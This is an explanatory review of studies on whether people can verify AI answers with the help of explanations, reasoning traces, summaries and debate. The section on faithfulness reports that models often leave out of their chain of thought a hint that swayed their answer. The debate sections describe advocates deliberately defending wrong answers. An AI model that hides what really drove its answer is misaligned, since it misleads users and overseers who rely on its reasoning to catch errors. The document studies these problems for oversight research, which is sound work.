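A person with no medical training is closer to a checker who cannot do the task. In a 2019 experiment reported in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), 4,302 crowd workers read a sentence from a radiology report and decided whether it described something normal or abnormal. One example was "No evidence of erosion in the incus and malleus" (two small bones in the ear).

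Some participants saw only the text, and others also saw a prediction from one of two simple classifiers, which were right 89% and 70% of the time. A third group also saw the words that most influenced the prediction, such as "normal" and "clear". At least three people judged each sentence in each version, and the researchers compared the majority's answer with an expert's.

Without help, the majority was right on 82% of the sentences, so laypeople could judge most of them correctly. The sentences it got wrong are more relevant here, and the table shows how often the majority was right on them when people had a prediction.

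| Classifier's prediction | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| Wrong | 25% | 50% |

People with explanations accepted more correct predictions and rejected more wrong ones. If explanations only increased trust, people would have rejected fewer wrong predictions. Genc and colleagues found that explanations of wrong predictions often listed words with no connection to disease, such as "left" or "canal", as signs of an abnormality. A layperson can see that "left" is not a symptom and may then reconsider the sentence.

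This is the best result for explanations in any of these medical experiments, but it rests on few cases. The analysis of sentences that the unaided majority got wrong had 184 observations. If a fifth of the predictions were wrong, as in the full experiment, then the 25% and 50% come from about 18 observations each. The questions also had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong prediction had the right one, whereas a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the correct one. Even with explanations, people did no better than chance when the prediction was wrong.

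On sentences that the unaided majority got right, explanations made no significant difference on average. That average combines right and wrong predictions, so some people could still have abandoned a correct answer. Even on these easier sentences, the odds of a correct final answer were about ten times as high after a right prediction as after a wrong one.

In Genc and colleagues' regression, explanations roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer when the classifier's confidence was low and had almost no effect when it was high. This conflicts with their abstract, where they write that explanations work better when the classifier is confident. The regression result makes more sense, because low-confidence predictions are most worth checking.

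These readers also had a radiologist's written description of the image, which patients with only a scan would not have. They only had to understand the description. The experiment suggests that highlighted words can help people check how a model has read a text, but it does not show that laypeople could check a diagnosis made from the image itself.

### What clinical expertise changes

Trivia enthusiasts were better than novices at recognising a computer's misleading help, and expertise seems to matter in medicine too. In the melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying instrument, gained slightly more when explanations were added to the model's diagnoses (the correlation between experience and gain was 0.2). Clinicians who said they rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate group when they saw only the diagnoses, and their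 accuracy fell the most when explanations were added.

In a study of insulin dosing, by contrast, explanations appear to have helped. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared the doses eight clinicians chose for 40 patients with those chosen by a panel of experts. The average error was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with the model's recommended dose and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. The four junior clinicians improved significantly, while the four senior ones barely changed.

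The two results are compatible because they have different baselines. The juniors improved relative to having no help at all, so much of their improvement may come from the recommended dose. Adding the explanation to the dose did not significantly improve accuracy for the group as a whole. Beginners have more to gain from good advice, whether or not they can check it. The melanoma result concerns what explanations add to advice the clinician already has, and that benefit depends more on the clinician's ability to judge the explanations.

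He and colleagues also tested ten cases in which they kept the model's recommended dose but shuffled the reasons, so that the explanation attributed the dose to the wrong features. They did not tell the clinicians. The system's benefit shrank and in some cases became a loss, especially for the juniors. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so some of the loss may just be clinicians feeling less sure. Still, the content of the explanation evidently affected them. That influence is only useful if bad explanations tend to accompany bad doses, and the researchers had removed any such link in this test by shuffling the reasons without changing the doses.

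The design of the real explanations could also make the check fail. Experts who reviewed early versions objected to items that contradicted medical knowledge. For example, one patient's insulin dose before lunch had dropped from 6 units to 3, and their blood sugar after lunch had then risen. The explanation presented this combination as a reason for a lower dose, when it should be a reason for a higher one. After the team added constraints to the program that generates explanations, it presented the combination as a reason for a higher dose.

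If the first explanation had misdescribed the model, the constraint corrected it. But if the model did treat the rise in blood sugar as a reason to give less insulin, the constraint hid a dangerous fault from the people qualified to notice it. Expert reviewers judged 74.3% of the items in the final explanations fully correct, up from 52.5%. These ratings measure how well the explanations agree with medical knowledge, which the model itself may still contradict.

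### Learning from outcomes whom to trust

If a doctor still disagrees with a model after seeing its explanation, the doctor has to decide which of them is more likely to be right, and the answer depends heavily on the doctor. The percentages in this table come from counts that Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) published in a reply to critics of the melanoma study. They counted how often clinicians and the model were right before and after the clinicians saw the model's diagnoses and explanations. The "best" clinicians are the 15 who were more accurate than the model in the first round, and the "worst" are the 20 in roughly the bottom quarter.

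| Clinicians | Own first diagnosis | Model alone | With model and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 109 | 66.2% | 80.4% | 72.6% |
| Best 15 | 87.3% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| Worst 20 | 46.7% | 76.1% | 63.6% |

The best clinicians made 26 mistakes alone and 38 with the model. Part of this increase is probably luck. Each clinician judged only about 14 lesions, so some of the best were lucky in the first round and would have done worse the next time anyway. Some of the worst would likewise have done better. But luck does not explain why the clinicians as a group gained so little from a model that was much more accurate than they were.

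Their first diagnosis disagreed with the model's 505 times, and the model was right in 359 of these cases. They switched to the model's diagnosis in 55% of the disagreements where it was right and 44% of those where it was wrong. They could somewhat tell when the model was right, but most would have done better to switch every time. The best 15 should have kept their own diagnosis every time, since the model was right in only 13 of their 39 disagreements with it.

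Clinicians cannot learn which group they belong to from an explanation of a single lesion, but they can from a series of biopsies. In a biopsy, a pathologist examines a tissue sample, which usually establishes whether it is cancer. Suppose a doctor writes down a diagnosis before looking at the model's and later compares both with the biopsy. If the model is right in 71% of their disagreements, as it was for the clinicians as a whole, there is a more than 99% chance that after 40 disagreements it will have been right more often than the doctor. At the rate of disagreement in the study, reaching 40 would take about 120 lesions.

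Biopsy results are also a biased sample, because doctors mostly take tissue from lesions that look suspicious. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, and a model flags 18 of them along with 82 harmless moles. If doctors biopsy only the flagged lesions, they will learn about the 82 false alarms but not about the two missed melanomas until those grow or spread. Even then, they may never connect the missed melanomas with the model's mistake. The doctors could easily come to trust the model too little when it flags a lesion and too much when it classifies one as harmless.

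Other outcomes are even harder to learn from. An anaesthetist finds out within five minutes whether the patient's oxygen has fallen. But if the anaesthetist responds to a warning by adjusting the ventilator and the oxygen stays normal, the adjustment may have prevented a fall, or the warning may have been a false alarm. A psychiatrist may wait months to see whether an antidepressant works, and even then doesn't learn whether a different drug would have worked for that patient.

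To prevent this kind of learning, Jacobs and colleagues told clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model. They wanted to see how clinicians reacted to individual recommendations without a general impression of the system's accuracy. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether clinicians can spot bad advice from an explanation alone. It is less informative about a clinic that uses the same model for years, where doctors could record its mistakes and learn which explanations tend to accompany them.

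## Step-by-step reasoning from language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for any answer it gives, right or wrong. Radiologists who read such arguments about scans showed little sign of checking the steps, even though they could have interpreted the scans themselves. Someone who cannot do the task needs the argument more and has fewer ways to find errors in it.

### What the user sees

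Many models now write a long chain of thought before they answer. A user may see this raw reasoning trace, a summary of it, or a justification that the model writes after it has the answer. According to Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek makes R1's trace available, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary.

One of their examples is a calculus problem with four possible answers. It asks for the value of

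∫ *x*² cos *x* / (1 + e^*x*) d*x*, from −π/2 to π/2

The correct option is π²/4 − 2, or about 0.47. In the raw trace, the model applies a shortcut, derives it again to check whether it is always valid, does the calculation, and then works out how to format the answer. The summary keeps the shortcut and the result but replaces the calculation with "After performing the necessary calculations", so a reader who wants to check the calculation has to do it themselves. The justification is a tidy derivation written by a second model, which was given the answer and told to explain why it was correct. The second model was given the same instruction when the answer was wrong.

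One step in the trace is that *x*² cos *x* is the derivative of (*x*² − 2) sin *x* + 2*x* cos *x*. Finding this expression takes two rounds of integration and checking it takes only one line of differentiation, but a reader who knows no calculus can't do either.

An even quicker check, which none of the texts includes, is to find an upper limit for the answer. The shortcut reduces the problem to the area under *x*² cos *x* between 0 and π/2. In that range *x*² is never more than 2.47, and the area under cos *x* is 1, so the answer cannot exceed 2.47. This rules out the other three options, which are larger than 4. Retracing a possible solution is therefore not always the easiest way to show that an answer is right.

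### Why fluent text can persuade without informing

A written explanation helps a reader judge an answer only if the reader can notice differences between explanations of right and wrong answers. Fluency is a poor guide because a language model's mistakes often read as smoothly as its correct answers.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers could tell from ordinary explanations whether a model's answers were right. They had GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old models, answer exam or trivia questions and explain their answers. Across two experiments, 301 people read the explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would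 give 0.5. With ordinary explanations, participants scored about 0.59 or 0.60 for each model. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore had information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

The second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure the model sounded. People were most confident when given long explanations, less confident with short ones, and least confident with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. Both scores are low partly because the tone was unrelated to the model's actual confidence.

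When Steyvers and colleagues counted only the cases in which the tone matched the model's confidence, people's estimates better separated right answers from wrong ones. Such wording works like a confidence score, in that readers can use it to judge how far to trust an answer but not to verify it. It did not make participants' own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of the same cases.

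More persuasive writing does not help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. All saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations led people to follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not change significantly. No explanation could have allowed people to verify these predictions, because people with identical profiles can have different outcomes.

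*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of a tutoring task, found that written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. Crowd workers were generally more prone to over-reliance than tutors, but the two groups did not differ significantly when they saw only written reasoning.

Readers notice some flaws in the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one chain of thought about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers had damaged some of the chains by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

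| Chain of thought | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

A missing step is the hardest flaw to see because there is no text to check against the facts. Park and colleagues found that it was also the most common flaw in the ordinary chains of thought they examined from six models. Confident wording, such as "it is evident that", cut the odds that a reader would report an error by nearly 40%.

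People who agreed with the model's verdict were less likely to report an error, and Park and colleagues conclude that users often equate trust with agreement. Finding an error could also have led people to disagree with the verdict. The study used moral questions whose answers are open to dispute, so it measures how well people find flaws in reasoning rather than how well they verify answers.

### A test with people who could not check the answer

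In Palod and colleagues' experiment, five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged R1's answers to entrance-examination problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each person judged eight answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, so that differences in difficulty would not distort the comparison, and the other four were drawn at random from a larger set.

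One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw the full trace, a summary of up to 250 words, a justification, or arguments for and against the answer. A single model wrote the arguments on both sides, whereas in a debate each advocate defends a different answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
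| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full trace accepted right answers much more often than people who saw no explanation, but accepted wrong answers about as often. The difference between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was as large as with arguments for and against, so the trace was informative by any ordinary standard. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative" and that only arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

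False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, although Palod and colleagues also write that traces and justifications significantly increased it. They attribute the high rate to the no-explanation group's limited knowledge of the subjects, but they had recruited all five groups in the same way. Only the one-sided justification led people to accept more wrong answers than the answer alone did.

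The sample is too small to rank the formats. Each percentage for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is a difference of about seven judgements. Even if all the judgements were independent, the result would be compatible with the format that gives arguments for and against an answer doing anything from reducing the acceptance of wrong answers by 21 points to increasing it by seven. The apparent advantage of the full trace over no explanation could also be due to chance. The study's main text includes no significance tests.

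On problems that participants said they could not solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with no explanation, 51.2% with a justification, 56.7% with arguments for and against, 57.0% with a summary and 58.9% with the full trace. The full trace also had the lowest false trust on these problems, at 43.9%, compared with 53.6% for the justification. These problems are the closest to the situation of a checker who cannot do the task, and even with the full trace, participants did only nine points better than guessing.

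People were no more cautious when they saw arguments for and against an answer. They accepted 57.3% of the answers, the same share as when they saw the answer alone. The arguments against an answer were also sometimes hard to use. For the calculus problem, they were mostly mistakes that someone could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for part of the calculation. A reader who cannot do the calculation cannot tell whether the model made that mistake.

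Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the justifications but only 56.5% of the traces, even though R1 produced the traces while solving the problems and a different model wrote the justifications afterwards.

When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged 55.8% of answers correctly. When they did not, they accepted it 35.6% of the time and judged 66.7% correctly. These percentages imply that about 56% of the unhelpful traces led to wrong answers, compared with about 45% of the helpful ones. Whether participants found a trace helpful was therefore a weak sign of whether its answer was right, and a poor basis for accepting it.

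### Finding errors in different formats

If readers have trouble checking a block of reasoning, a better layout might help. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats with 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 attempted 140 problems in every format, involving school arithmetic, logic, or facts from several passages, and the researchers kept the 27 it got right every time. They planted a single error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions and asked participants to find it.

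One format gave a direct answer with little reasoning to inspect. The table shows the other five.

| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on sound reasoning | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Chain chosen by majority vote among several | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan followed by solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
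| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain chains of thought did best on both measures, but 62% of participants preferred one of the last three formats, which are more structured. Participants most often said that errors were easiest to locate in the series of smaller problems, but that format produced the most false alarms.

Some of these differences rest on very few judgements. Each person judged each format only once in this task, and the percentages for plain chains are consistent with 21 of 22 errors located and two false alarms out of 26. Three more false alarms would have brought plain chains close to the worst format's false-alarm rate. Their advantage over plans in locating errors is too large for a few judgements to explain. But participants saw the same problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without, so they may have found errors by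 noticing that one version disagreed with the rest. For the factual problems, the researchers planted errors in only two formats, the series of smaller problems and the template, which makes those two harder to compare with the others.

Many participants could probably have solved the arithmetic and logic problems themselves. They also had to find a fault in the reasoning, which is different from deciding whether the answer is right.

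Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* that changing the format helps, which looks like the opposite result. They analysed results from 125 students, who each checked ten solutions to school arithmetic problems in one of four formats. The ordinary format was a chain of thought in paragraphs. The other three were interactive and showed the reasoning as highlighted steps, lines of simple computer code or a diagram. All three kept the problem and a summary of its facts beside the solution, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared.

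| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

People judged solutions significantly more accurately with each of the three interactive formats than with the ordinary one, but their accuracy did not differ significantly among the interactive formats. No two formats differed significantly in the time people took.

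Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups, so the first column of results gives little evidence of whether students could tell right from wrong. How often they located the faulty step is much better evidence, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a random guess would usually miss. The students were far past school arithmetic, so the experiment shows that a good layout helps competent readers find errors, but not whether it helps people who couldn't solve the problem.

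Lim and colleagues changed what the model wrote, while Zhou and colleagues kept the same reasoning and made each step easier to compare with the problem. A reader given a plan and a solution has to check both, and also whether the solution follows the plan. Lim and colleagues' plain chains were already divided into separate steps, so they resembled Zhou and colleagues' interactive steps more than the paragraphs in that study. Readers located 95.5% of the errors in those plain chains, which left little for a better layout to improve. Both results fit the view that readers benefit when they can compare each step with the facts, and that extra structure is useful only if it makes this easier.

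Raw traces are much longer than these solutions. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) turned R1's traces into interactive charts with summaries, which readers could open to see the original text. One trace answered a question about a girl who sells 48 hair clips in April and half as many in May. About 65% of its steps were rechecking and refining, although the problem needs only one division and one addition.

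The 18 participants generally described the model's strategy better with the charts and found the task easier, but they did not become better at judging the answers. They were right 17 times out of 18 with the raw text, and 16 and 17 times with the two kinds of chart. The questions were too easy to reveal an improvement, but the study shows that understanding what a model did is different from checking its answer. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) likewise found that readers rated raw R1 traces harder to interpret and more demanding than summaries or explanations written afterwards. Yet in Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw raw traces judged answers at least as well as people who saw the easier texts.

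### Whether the text describes the model's reasoning

A chain of thought may not be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to the question, such as a statement that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

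*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, and the hints influenced 10,276 answers. Models acknowledged the influence 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. This rate depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. It was also lower for hints based on consistency (35.5%) than for hints that appealed to a user's or expert's opinion (53.9%).

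A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answer texts, so users who see only the final text will miss most of them. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognise, but final texts are usually shorter and leave out much else. The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, and three methods of deciding this gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

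Another approach is to change the reasoning and see what happens to the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that such tests can measure different things. Removing steps shows whether the model needs its chain of thought, while planting an error shows whether the model follows a chain that is wrong. A model might need to write something to solve a problem and still ignore a mistake in what it wrote.

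Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps without changing them. They stopped a small model after each step and had it finish the solution 50 times from that point. The importance of a step is how much it changes the probability of reaching a given answer:

importance = P(answer, after the step) − P(answer, before the step)

In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and rechecked its work. The first time, the probability of its eventual answer did not change. The second time, it found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look equally important in the text. Across many solutions, language models that read the text could only partly identify the steps that mattered. Training a model to identify them helped considerably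 for solutions with wrong answers, but much less for those with right answers.

Steps that changed the probability of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points were rare, but nearly every solution to the hardest problems had at least one. Many solutions to easier problems had none. When Du and colleagues switched on a model's longer reasoning mode, the share of solutions that were likely from the first step to end correctly rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. That inference is too strong, because the model still wrote out its reasoning in each of the 50 continuations. A model that needs its reasoning but reliably reasons well would give the same result.

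Judging a model's process from its text is risky because a careful-looking self-check may reassure a reader even if it had no effect on the answer. A step that did not affect the model's answer can still be essential to a proof that the answer is right.

### What an unfaithful argument is still worth

Suppose a model picks the right answer to the calculus problem only because the question says a professor favours it, then writes a valid derivation that doesn't mention the professor. The derivation is unfaithful because it leaves out the model's reason for picking the answer. Like a valid route through a maze, it still proves the answer to a reader who checks every step.

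An argument helps less when the reader may overlook its flaws. In an invented example, a model gives 800 right answers with sound arguments and 200 wrong answers with flawed ones. Accepting every answer would give false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) of 20%. Instead, the reader rejects an answer after seeing an error in its argument, and sees errors at the same rates as Park and colleagues' participants. The reader accepts 676 of the right answers and rejects the other 124 because of errors that are not there. If the flaws are contradictions, the reader also accepts 62 wrong answers, and false trust is 8.4%. If the flaws are missing steps, the reader accepts 121 wrong answers, and false trust is 15.2%.

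A model can make a mistake in its reasoning and still reach the right answer. Palod and colleagues cite research that found only a loose link between whether a reasoning trace is correct and whether its answer is.

Faithfulness matters for the parts of an argument that the reader takes on trust. A student may be able to differentiate but not know why the shortcut in the calculus problem is valid. If the student assumes that the model got it right, the professor's influence matters, because it suggests that the model might have defended the answer even if it were wrong. The student can take less on trust by checking more of the argument. The shortcut works because 1/(1 + e^*x*) and 1/(1 + e^−*x*) always add to 1. A calculator gives 0.269 and 0.731 when *x* is 1, and a line of algebra proves that the sum is 1 for every *x*.

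## Arguments for and against an answer

A reader who cannot check every step of an argument could get help from an opponent who tries to prove the argument wrong. The reader then only has to judge whether a particular objection is sound, which may be much easier than finding it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a game called debate. Two AI systems argue for their answers to a question, and a judge who could not have worked out the answer decides which one wins.

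### How a debate works

Each advocate states an answer, and the two then take turns making short statements up to a limit. Only one advocate can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had forgotten about the passport and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice does not expect any reply to change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins.

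Alice cannot drop Alaska and propose Hawaii, even if Hawaii is better than both, because Bali was enough to defeat her original answer. This rule keeps debates short. The advocates follow a single chain of objections and replies instead of comparing the weather, beaches and cost of every destination. That chain is evidence about what it leaves out only if both advocates are good at finding each other's weak points. The method therefore depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

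A debate could settle some claims that are hard to check from one explanation. Highlighting a route through a maze does not prove that the route is the shortest, because the reader would have to rule out every other route. But an opponent who knows a shorter route can show it, and the judge can count the squares in both. If a capable opponent shows none, the judge has some reason to think none exists.

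Irving and colleagues describe a similar way to check a count of prime numbers. In a small invented version, Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four primes up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges that figure. Alice divides it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second figure, and she says one of the two primes is 13 or 14 and the other is 15 or 16. Bob challenges the claim about 15 or 16, and Alice has to choose one. She picks 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. The judge has added a few small numbers and tested one number instead of 16. For a range of a million numbers, 20 divisions would be enough.

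In complexity theory, a judge who sees one explanation can settle problems in NP, where every "yes" answer has a certificate, a proof that can be checked quickly. If two perfect advocates debate for enough turns, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more. Irving and colleagues present this result as an analogy. Human judges make mistakes and no advocate is perfect, so only experiments can show whether debate works in practice.

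### Adding arguments to quotations

Parrish and colleagues tested the simplest version, in which each side makes one argument and neither replies. They hired 14 experienced freelance writers and assigned them right or wrong answers to defend. For each answer, a writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and chose one to three quotations from the text. The published collection covers 112 texts and has 2,944 arguments, half of them for right answers. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended, and 50 cents for a wrong answer, which is harder to defend.

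The judges were 194 crowd workers, and three answered each question. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They had the 90 seconds with the story for every question. For some questions they also saw the quotations, and for others both the quotations and the arguments. Each judge worked under all three conditions but never saw the same question twice.

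The researchers picked each wrong option because it had often fooled hurried readers, because people who had read the whole story considered it the most tempting wrong answer, or for both reasons. The table shows the judges' accuracy for each group of questions.

| What judges could see | Had fooled hurried readers | Tempting to full readers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
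| Story and quotations | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by four to ten points in every group. Adding the arguments lowered it by two to five points, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

The arguments may have distracted judges from the evidence. Two arguments of the maximum length take about 40 seconds to read, but the median time per question was only 3 seconds longer with arguments (57 seconds) than without (54 seconds). Unless most arguments were very short, judges must have skimmed them or spent less time on everything else. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, although arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length.

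Parrish and colleagues considered several reasons for the result. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had stopped using them after finding them misleading, but these judges were no more or less accurate than the rest. The time limit is also an unlikely cause, because pilot tests with limits from 60 to 120 seconds gave almost the same accuracy. The researchers thought it more important that the writers had worked independently, so that no argument pointed out what was wrong with the other. (Palod and colleagues' arguments for and against an answer had a similar weakness, since one model wrote both sides and had nothing to gain by exposing a flaw.)

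Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, by having professional writers add a rebuttal to each argument. The judges, the 16 best performers from a pilot group of 32, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. After the rebuttals, judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Those who also saw the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage judges to decline unless they were at least 75% sure, judges were right 66.7% of the time and wrong 13.7% without arguments, and right 64.7% and wrong 13.3% with them. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was significant.

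One question from the follow-up suggests that the writing added so little because a judge who reads the key quotation hardly needs the argument around it. The question was whether an alien ship mainly wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters. The writer arguing for the bounty hunters said that only they would insist on undamaged captives. The rebuttal quoted the ship's statement that its masters just wanted to question and examine the passengers.

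The two experiments are therefore good evidence that the writers' prose added nothing to the quotations. They are weaker evidence against debate, because the quotations, which did help, also came from advocates on opposite sides.

### Hiding the text from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of story but hid it from the judge. The advocates could quote from it, and software showed the judge which quotations were word for word. Nineteen people, including 12 members of a university debating team, took turns as advocates and judges. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

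For comparison, the researchers introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single advocate who defends the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. The difference in accuracy was barely statistically significant. The researchers had also added consultancy partway through the project, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled.

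The judges' mistakes help to explain the difference. Consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest advocate had not used the evidence well, which was the most common problem.

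Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 was the advocate. The model often repeated quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model drafted 16 versions of each argument, and a second step selected the most persuasive. The first two rows of the table show Michael and colleagues' results, and the last two show Khan and colleagues'.

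| Advocates | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In Khan and colleagues' study, letting human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy. This is surprising, because judges can use questions to direct the advocates to whatever seems most doubtful.

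Hiding the text changes the result partly because it leaves judges more room to improve. Judges who cannot see a story can do little better than guess, while Parrish and colleagues' judges were right about two-thirds of the time with the story alone. But verified quotations also give the judge evidence that no advocate can fake. Suppose one advocate says that a character died in a crash, and the other quotes a line that she speaks the next day. The judge can settle that point without reading the rest of the story or trusting either advocate. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, an advocate defending a wrong answer could invent a different story in which it is right.

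Irving and colleagues had relied on the same principle in a small experiment with handwritten digits. A program acting as the judge saw only six pixels of each image. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when an honest advocate and a liar took turns choosing them. Neither could misreport a pixel, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance. Without that commitment, accuracy was 74.4%.

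Khan and colleagues also measured how much quotations and arguments each contribute, using a language model as the judge. The judge did best with quotations alone, worse with both, and worst with arguments alone, so the arguments helped the side that was wrong. This fits Parrish and colleagues' results. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues tested people who saw only the quotations, so the arguments may have contributed little to their human judges' success, including the 88% accuracy in Khan and colleagues' study.

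A quotation usually settles one disputed point rather than the whole question. Michael and colleagues excluded questions that a sentence or two could answer. Questions such as which scene best shows Si Pond's humility are harder still, because they require weighing several pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest having one advocate summarise all the evidence and letting the other attack any part of the summary. They acknowledge that this may not work when the judge cannot combine the parts by a simple rule, such as adding them up.

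### When nothing is hidden

In many tasks, the judge can see everything the advocates see but cannot reason about it as well. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine tasks, including six of this kind. Five of the six were text questions on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the sixth also used images. In the other three tasks, the advocates could read a text that the judge could not. All the advocates and judges were language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued as the advocates, and the judges were mostly weaker models.

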